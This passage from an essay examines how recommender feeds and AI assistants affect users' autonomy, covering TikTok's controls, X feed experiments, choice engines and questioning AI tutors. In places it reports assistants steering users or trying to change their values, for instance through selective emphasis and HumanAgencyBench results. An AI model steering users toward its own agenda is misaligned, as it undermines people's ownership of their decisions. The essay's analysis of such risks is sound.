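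Nobody outside the companies seems to know how many people use these controls. Fabbri notes that in August 2025 the Commission was still seeking outside experts to help it find out how often users switch to a feed not based on profiling. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research suggesting that few people adopt such controls, because the controls are awkward or don't work well.

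Even an exact figure would be ambiguous. If 4% of users chose the non-profiled feed, the company could conclude that the other 96% prefer the profiled one, while a critic could conclude that most of them never considered the choice. A regulator could test this by giving a random half of new users the non-profiled feed first. If nearly all of them switched to the profiled feed within a month, the company would be right. If most people in both halves kept the feed they started with, the 4% figure would mainly reflect the default.

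Kaplan and colleagues tested whether TikTok's controls change what people see. They set up automated accounts that watched 25 videos about cooking, fitness or sports betting, then scrolled through 200 videos in the main feed and watched only those on their topic. The researchers copied each account's viewing history to new accounts so they could compare the effects of different behavior after the same history. Some copies then skipped every video, while others watched the videos on their topic and marked them "Not Interested". Both methods reduced how much of the unwanted topic appeared, and the "Not Interested" button usually worked better. But users can reach the button only through the "Share" menu or by pressing and holding a video, so many may not know it exists.

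In the last stage, some accounts stopped objecting and started watching their old topic again. Many of their feeds soon filled up with it, more often for cooking and fitness than for betting. TikTok had not simply ignored the button, since these accounts had gone back to watching. This is still a problem for someone like Dan, who wants to drink less. If he tells a site that he wants no more videos about wine and then watches several on a bad evening, the software may treat the lapse as a change of mind, when it could ask him instead.

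Controls on other platforms may do less. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, reported in 2022 that YouTube's "Not interested" button prevented only about 11% of unwanted recommendations and blocking a channel about 43%. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) quotes KPMG's auditors, who could not determine whether TikTok's options had altered recommendations appropriately throughout the period they examined.

Tools meant to help people stop using an app have similar weaknesses. In February 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) listed infinite scroll, autoplay and the highly personalised recommender among the features at issue. The Commission also found TikTok's screen-time tools easy to dismiss, according to Lexology Pro's *TikTok to challenge "categorically false" DSA addictive design findings* (2026). TikTok rejects the findings, which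 are not final.

Switching off an algorithm may also come too late to undo its effects. In 2023, researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, report that people who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed used the platform more and adopted more conservative opinions on some matters. People who moved the other way did not show a comparable change. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off.

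This may explain why earlier experiments on Meta's platforms found little political effect from switching the algorithm off. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* points out that those experiments could not establish whether the algorithm had already shaped people's views. Neither change on X made a detectable difference to which party people said they supported, but switching a system off evidently ends its influence without necessarily reversing the effects it has already had.

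Ruth's assistant would be harder to switch off than a feed. A version that knew nothing about her would help little with her knee, so a single switch for all personalisation would make her choose between full dependence and almost no help. Separate controls would suit her better. For example, she could let the assistant use her health data to explain treatments but tell it never to advise her whether to take a job or leave a partner.

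### Users who keep coming back

Mark Zuckerberg gives a more ambitious reply, arguing that billions of users would reject AI agents that worked against their interests. Dismissing this completely would be patronising, because someone who has used an assistant every day for a year knows things about its effects on her life that a critic doesn't.

But people use some things more without liking them more. The algorithmic feed on X raised engagement, but that alone does not show whether users were glad to spend more time there. Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues compared use with liking more directly in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025). They asked each participant about two sets of tweets: those that Twitter's engagement-based ranking chose for the participant, and the latest from accounts the participant followed.

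Participants slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, which gives Zuckerberg some support, but they did not prefer the political tweets it selected. Those tweets were angrier and more hostile towards political opponents, and they left readers with a worse opinion of the other side. The researchers then worked out what people would have seen if the platform had ranked tweets by what users said they wanted. This ranking would have shown them less anger and hostility, but possibly also fewer opposing views. So asking people what they want corrects some of the mistakes of engagement-based ranking, but it can give them a narrower view of politics than is good for them.

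An assistant's ratings are no more reliable as evidence. Users rated disempowering conversations with Claude more favorably than average, and in the British trial, most people followed the advice without any lasting gain in well-being. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which people preferred AI advice that experts judged to be of lower quality. Users' satisfaction would be more convincing if it lasted once they were better informed. Many of the people who donated their chat histories decided that they used AI too much after they saw the analysis. Before that, a company would have counted their continued use as approval.

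### Doctors, friends and maps

People have never decided everything alone. Ruth could defer to her surgeon, her sister or a road map, and hardly anyone would call her unfree. Sunstein generalizes this argument in *Nudging and Choice Architecture*. He holds that objecting to nudging as such is pointless, because somebody or something always shapes how options appear. Governments and companies nudge, but so do customs, markets and the weather.

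In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) doubts that this proves much. In his example, an employer can enrol staff in a pension plan automatically, leave them out unless they apply, or refuse to let them continue until they answer. He accepts that some defaults have to exist, because people couldn't cope if every choice required an answer. However, he thinks researchers have had to work hard to find wordings that reliably change what people choose, and that for many choices the wording makes little difference on average. He also objects to Sunstein's broad use of "choice architecture". Many old towns grew without a plan, and calling their layout "urban planning" would not show that planning is inevitable. Similarly, the weather affects Ruth's choices, but that doesn't justify a company in designing them.

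The Cosmos Institute trains and funds technologists. Its *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* accepts part of Sunstein's argument, that people have always lived within structures such as law, schools and markets. It distinguishes technology that extends a person's abilities from technology that arranges her choices, imitates her judgment or acts in her place. This distinction helps to separate a map from an assistant that books operations, but it does not separate the assistant from Ruth's sister, who also offers ready-made judgments. The assistant and the sister differ in how many people each advises, how closely each can fit the advice to Ruth, and who else gains from it.

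When many people rely on one adviser, a single mistake can affect them all. Suppose a city has 100 doctors, and each has a 10% chance of favouring an outdated knee operation. If they form their opinions independently, about ten of them will favour it, and a patient who asks two doctors may hear them disagree. Now suppose everyone consults one assistant with the same 10% chance of error. The average error rate is the same, but there is a 90% chance that nobody gets the bad advice and a 10% chance that everybody does. If everybody does, a patient who asks her neighbours will find that they were all told the same thing. But a company can test one assistant on thousands of cases and correct it for everyone overnight, which no one can do with 100 doctors.

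Cheng and colleagues add that if many people defer to the same few systems on personal questions, the providers gain disproportionate influence over those people's values. A doctor may shape her patients' views about their health, but she has little influence over a whole country's views on marriage.

Personalisation makes it harder for people to notice such influence. When a government puts a warning on every bottle of sugary drink, people can argue about the warning because they have all seen it. Koralus points out that if an AI shows the warning only to some of them, they no longer share that experience. If everyone receives different nudges, they may share only a general notice that nudges exist, which he compares to the cookie banners on European websites. Doctors also fit their advice to the patient, but another doctor can read the notes and judge whether the advice was reasonable.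 An outside auditor could do something similar for an assistant if the company recorded what it showed each person and gave the auditor access to those records.

Sunstein and Bar-Gill (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Harm* that personalisation can help consumers in many ways and that forbidding it would have drawbacks. They add that the same techniques can exploit consumers who lack information or have predictable biases, and that unsophisticated consumers are especially vulnerable.

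Human advisers also have their own interests. A private surgeon may earn more by operating, and a friend may not want Ruth to move away. But Ruth usually knows about these interests and can allow for them. Bits of Freedom, which was suing Meta at the time, says the company gains by moving people towards the feed where it can show the most ads based on interests and behaviour. Outsiders can also try to influence a system's advice. Koralus notes that agencies already sell services to get businesses mentioned in ChatGPT's answers. The more people rely on one system's criteria, the more there is to gain from manipulating those criteria.

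Cheng and colleagues compare AI models with the Oracle of Delphi, tarot cards and coin flips. They cite research suggesting that people who use these older methods benefit mostly from putting the question into words and noticing how they react to the answer. If Ruth flips a coin, it lands on staying in her job, and her heart sinks, she has learned that she may want to leave. An AI assistant leaves her less to interpret because its answer is specific and confident. Unlike a coin, it may also lean towards whatever she seems to want.

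### Better outcomes with an opt-out

Sunstein thinks some of this influence would be welcome. In several articles, starting with *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (Sunstein, 2024), he has developed the idea of a "choice engine", an AI that helps people choose products or services that suit them better. It is meant to reduce what economists call internalities, the harms people do to their future selves. People may do this because they lack information or give too little weight to the future.

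Suppose Ruth is choosing between two cars that she likes equally. One costs £20,000 and uses £1,500 of fuel a year, while the other costs £21,500 and uses £1,000. She notices the purchase price and buys the first. Over eight years, she will spend £32,000 on it, £2,500 more than she would have spent on the other. A choice engine could show the totals first or suggest the second car, and she could still buy either.

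Personalisation strengthens this case. Koralus cites research finding that warning labels for sugary drinks had only a small effect on people with poor self-control, and a greater effect on people who had no such problem and disliked seeing the labels. An AI could in principle warn only the people it would help. Sunstein (2026), in *Liberal AI*, argues that choice engines authorised or required by law could improve welfare while preserving autonomy and respecting dignity. He also warns that self-interested companies might use them to exploit people's biases, and calls for legal safeguards against deception and manipulation.

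Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* objects to choice engines even when they work as intended. It distinguishes agency, a person's ability to get what she wants, from autonomy, her authority over the standards by which she decides what to want. A choice engine could increase her agency while reducing her autonomy. Sunstein measures success by welfare and freedom of choice, so his approach would show an improvement whether Ruth exercised good judgment or the engine exercised it for her.

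The institute is particularly concerned about the standard the engine would apply. As it describes Sunstein's proposal, the engine steers people towards what they would choose if they were "adequately informed and free from behavioral biases". Somebody has to decide what counts as a bias. If Ruth spends £300 on a weekend with her mother when she had planned to save it, she may have lacked self-control, or she may have remembered what she cares about. An engine that treats the weekend as an error will steer her away from such weekends. Over time, it may shape her preferences to match its recommendations, and she may feel that she is becoming more rational.

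The car is different because Ruth wants to spend less for the same benefit. She sets the standard herself, and the engine only does the arithmetic. Sunstein's argument works well for choices like that, but it gets weaker the more the engine has to judge what Ruth should care about. An opt-out doesn't fix this, because she can't easily reject a standard she doesn't know the engine is using.

The institute also predicts a ratchet, in which deferring to the engine makes people worse at choosing and so gives them more reason to defer. Suppose the engine chooses correctly 85% of the time and Ruth 70%. After some years of deference, her own rate falls to 65%. Her decline would not show in her results, because she follows the engine's choices and they are still right 85% of the time. As evidence that something like this is already happening, the institute cites a 2025 study by Bastani and colleagues,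 in which high-school students with ChatGPT did 48% better on practice work and 17% worse in an exam without it. But those students were still learning the skill, and an adult who has bought several cars may lose less by asking for help with the next one.

Koralus has a related worry about defaults that suit people today. When employers guaranteed their staff's pensions, staff could reasonably ignore them. After many employers stopped, people who had never planned for retirement had to start. Automatic enrolment helps them now, but it may leave them just as unprepared for the next change. He concludes that designers should judge a default partly by how it affects people's ability to adapt.

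He is less convincing when he asks who would buy an AI that gives them warnings they dislike. He infers that most nudges make sense only if someone other than the user controls the AI. But Dan asked for this kind of help with his drinking, and some people will pay for a system that restrains them, as they already pay personal trainers.

### Written rules about autonomy

Developers also reply that they have told their models to respect people's judgment. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 to describe how the model should behave, calls for "fostering independent thinking over reliance on Claude". It accepts reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection", such as when someone wants working code and doesn't want to learn programming. OpenAI's Model Spec, its rules for model behaviour, states in its 2025 versions that the assistant must not steer users "in pursuit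 of an agenda of its own". It counts selective emphasis and concealing relevant facts as steering, so it would forbid the assistant to pick mostly happy stories to change Ruth's mind about her career.

These commitments are better than a promise to keep users satisfied, but they can conflict. Suppose Ruth writes that she has thought enough about the job and just wants to know what to do. The assistant could respect her right to run her life by answering, or it could encourage independent thinking by declining to choose for her. Asking what she would endorse on reflection does not settle this, because the assistant has to predict what she would conclude.

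HumanAgencyBench, an independent test from 2025, found only low to moderate support for human agency among the assistants it covered. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding attempts to change users' values. The benchmark relied on AI models to write and score the test cases, and it may penalise the kind of honest objection a good friend would make. Developers have also released many new models since. Still, the results show that a developer can do well on one aspect of autonomy and badly on another, so a general promise to respect autonomy is not enough to rely on.

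A company can also change its rules whenever it likes, which, as republican political theorists would point out, leaves its users dependent on its goodwill. An outside body could reduce that dependence by testing each new model against the published rules and reporting the results.

### An AI that asks questions

Koralus believes that refusing AI help and accepting its advice both carry serious risks. He defines agency, much as the Cosmos Institute does, as the ability to take effective steps towards one's goals. Modern life involves so many complicated choices that people who refuse AI help may lose agency, especially if they compete with others who accept it. He uses the phrase "autocomplete for life" for the other risk, that people who let AI frame their choices may keep their agency but lose their autonomy, by which he means ownership of their judgments.

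His solution starts from how questions can change a person's mind. Suppose Ruth thinks that anyone with a true and justified belief has knowledge. A philosopher asks her to imagine checking the time at noon on a watch that, unknown to her, has stopped at twelve. Her belief about the time would be true and justified, but she would probably say that she didn't know the time. If she gives up her definition, the new view is her own, even though someone else thought of the question.

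Koralus generalises this with the idea of "erotetic equilibrium", from the Greek word for a question. A person's judgment is in equilibrium if she would still hold it after considering an appropriate range of questions. She doesn't have to consider them all, which would be impossible. In one of his examples, a man in a hurry orders fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby. His quick decision is in equilibrium because he would choose the same meal after long thought. If the delivery app shows him a large sign about today's most popular dishes, he may order one because he is afraid of missing out. He would not make that choice after reflection, although the app has removed nothing from the menu.

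Koralus therefore wants AI to behave like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure that a student faces the main questions about a subject but doesn't try to convert her to his own view. For Ruth's job, such an assistant might ask what she would do if her mother fell ill, which parts of her present work she would miss, and whether she would still want the job if it involved no presentations. It would draw on questions that communities of thoughtful people have found important. Koralus also requires that the system protect the privacy of the user's thoughts, that neither companies nor governments be able to change it without her permission, and that she be able to choose among competing systems.

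Questions can manipulate people too. If the assistant asks Ruth five questions about regret over missed careers and one about her mother, it has steered her almost as surely as a recommendation would. Koralus recognises this in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Vice-Chancellor's Colloquium on AI Keynote Lecture*, where he says that no fixed sequence of questions separates a philosopher from a sophist, who argues to win. The difference is that the philosopher is trying to find the truth with the other person. He suggests that an AI might need some autonomy of its own to do this.

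That makes his proposal hard to verify, because Ruth can see the questions but not the aim behind them. An auditor could at least check whether the assistant asks about both sides of a decision equally often, and whether its questions push most users towards the same answer. As an early sign that his goal is realistic, Koralus mentions research in which conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. But the AI in that research was trying to persuade people out of a particular belief, which his tutor would not do.

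The effort seems manageable for important choices. If Ruth spent ten minutes answering questions about each of her 100 choices, she would spend about 17 hours over the year. She could not do the same for every meal and film, but Koralus does not expect her to. A person can arrange her life so that her quick decisions are usually good, for instance by filling the fridge with food she would choose on reflection.

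### What happened when researchers tried it

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested ways of making people think before they follow an AI. Their 199 participants tried to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal by replacing an ingredient. Most received suggestions from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. One group had to make their own decision before they saw the suggestion, another had to wait for it, and a third saw it only if they asked. These three groups followed wrong suggestions less often than people who received a suggestion and an explanation immediately, but they still followed some.

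Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than they helped others. This fits a prediction in the Cosmos Institute's criticism of Sunstein that people with strong habits of deliberation will use AI as a tool while others hand their judgment over to it. A design that mainly helps the first group could widen the gap between the two groups.

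In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), Valdemar Danry and colleagues asked 204 people to judge whether statements were logically sound. Participants judged more accurately when an AI turned its explanation of a possible flaw into a question than when it stated the explanation directly or when they had no AI. The AI still chose what to ask about, so participants were not reasoning independently, but they had to complete the last step themselves.

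Bastani and colleagues' study of students also tested a second version of the software, which gave hints, designed with teachers' help, instead of answers. Students who used it did 127% better on practice work than those without AI, a bigger gain than with ordinary ChatGPT. In the mathematics exam, taken without AI, they did about as well as students who had never used it, so the hints largely prevented the harm but brought no improvement over ordinary practice.

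All three trials used tasks with right answers, so the researchers could count mistakes. Cheng and colleagues observe that most research on reliance also uses such tasks. But whether Ruth should leave her partner has no right answer that researchers could check against. A trial on such questions would have to measure something else, such as whether people could give their own reasons for a decision and still accepted those reasons a year later.

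Users can change some of this themselves through how they word a request. In each of Cheng and colleagues' four tasks, Ruth could hand over the judgment or keep it:

| What Ruth is doing | Handing over the judgment | Keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding someone | What did he mean by this message? | What are some things he could have meant? |
| Judging an action | Was I wrong to cancel? | How might each of us see it? |
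| Choosing | Should I take the job? | What should I find out before I decide? |
| Writing | Write my reply to him. | Is anything in my draft unclear? |

How people ask depends partly on the system. In an experiment with 520 people, Cheng and colleagues found that those who saw AI as warmer and thought better of it were more likely to use it as an oracle. In a longer study of about 95,000 messages from 1,015 people, they found more oracle requests when the model tended to take a particular side. A developer who makes an assistant friendlier and more opinionated may therefore make its users more deferential, and cannot attribute their deference to free choice alone.

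A questioning assistant would also have to compete for users. If people dislike being asked for their own view first, they will rate it lower and may switch to one that just answers. A developer that trains on ratings and earns money from use would then have good reason to drop the questions, even if they worked. One solution is to let people decide in advance when they want to be asked. Ruth could tell her assistant to fill in her tax form without comment, but to ask what she thinks before giving an opinion about her job, her health or her relationships.
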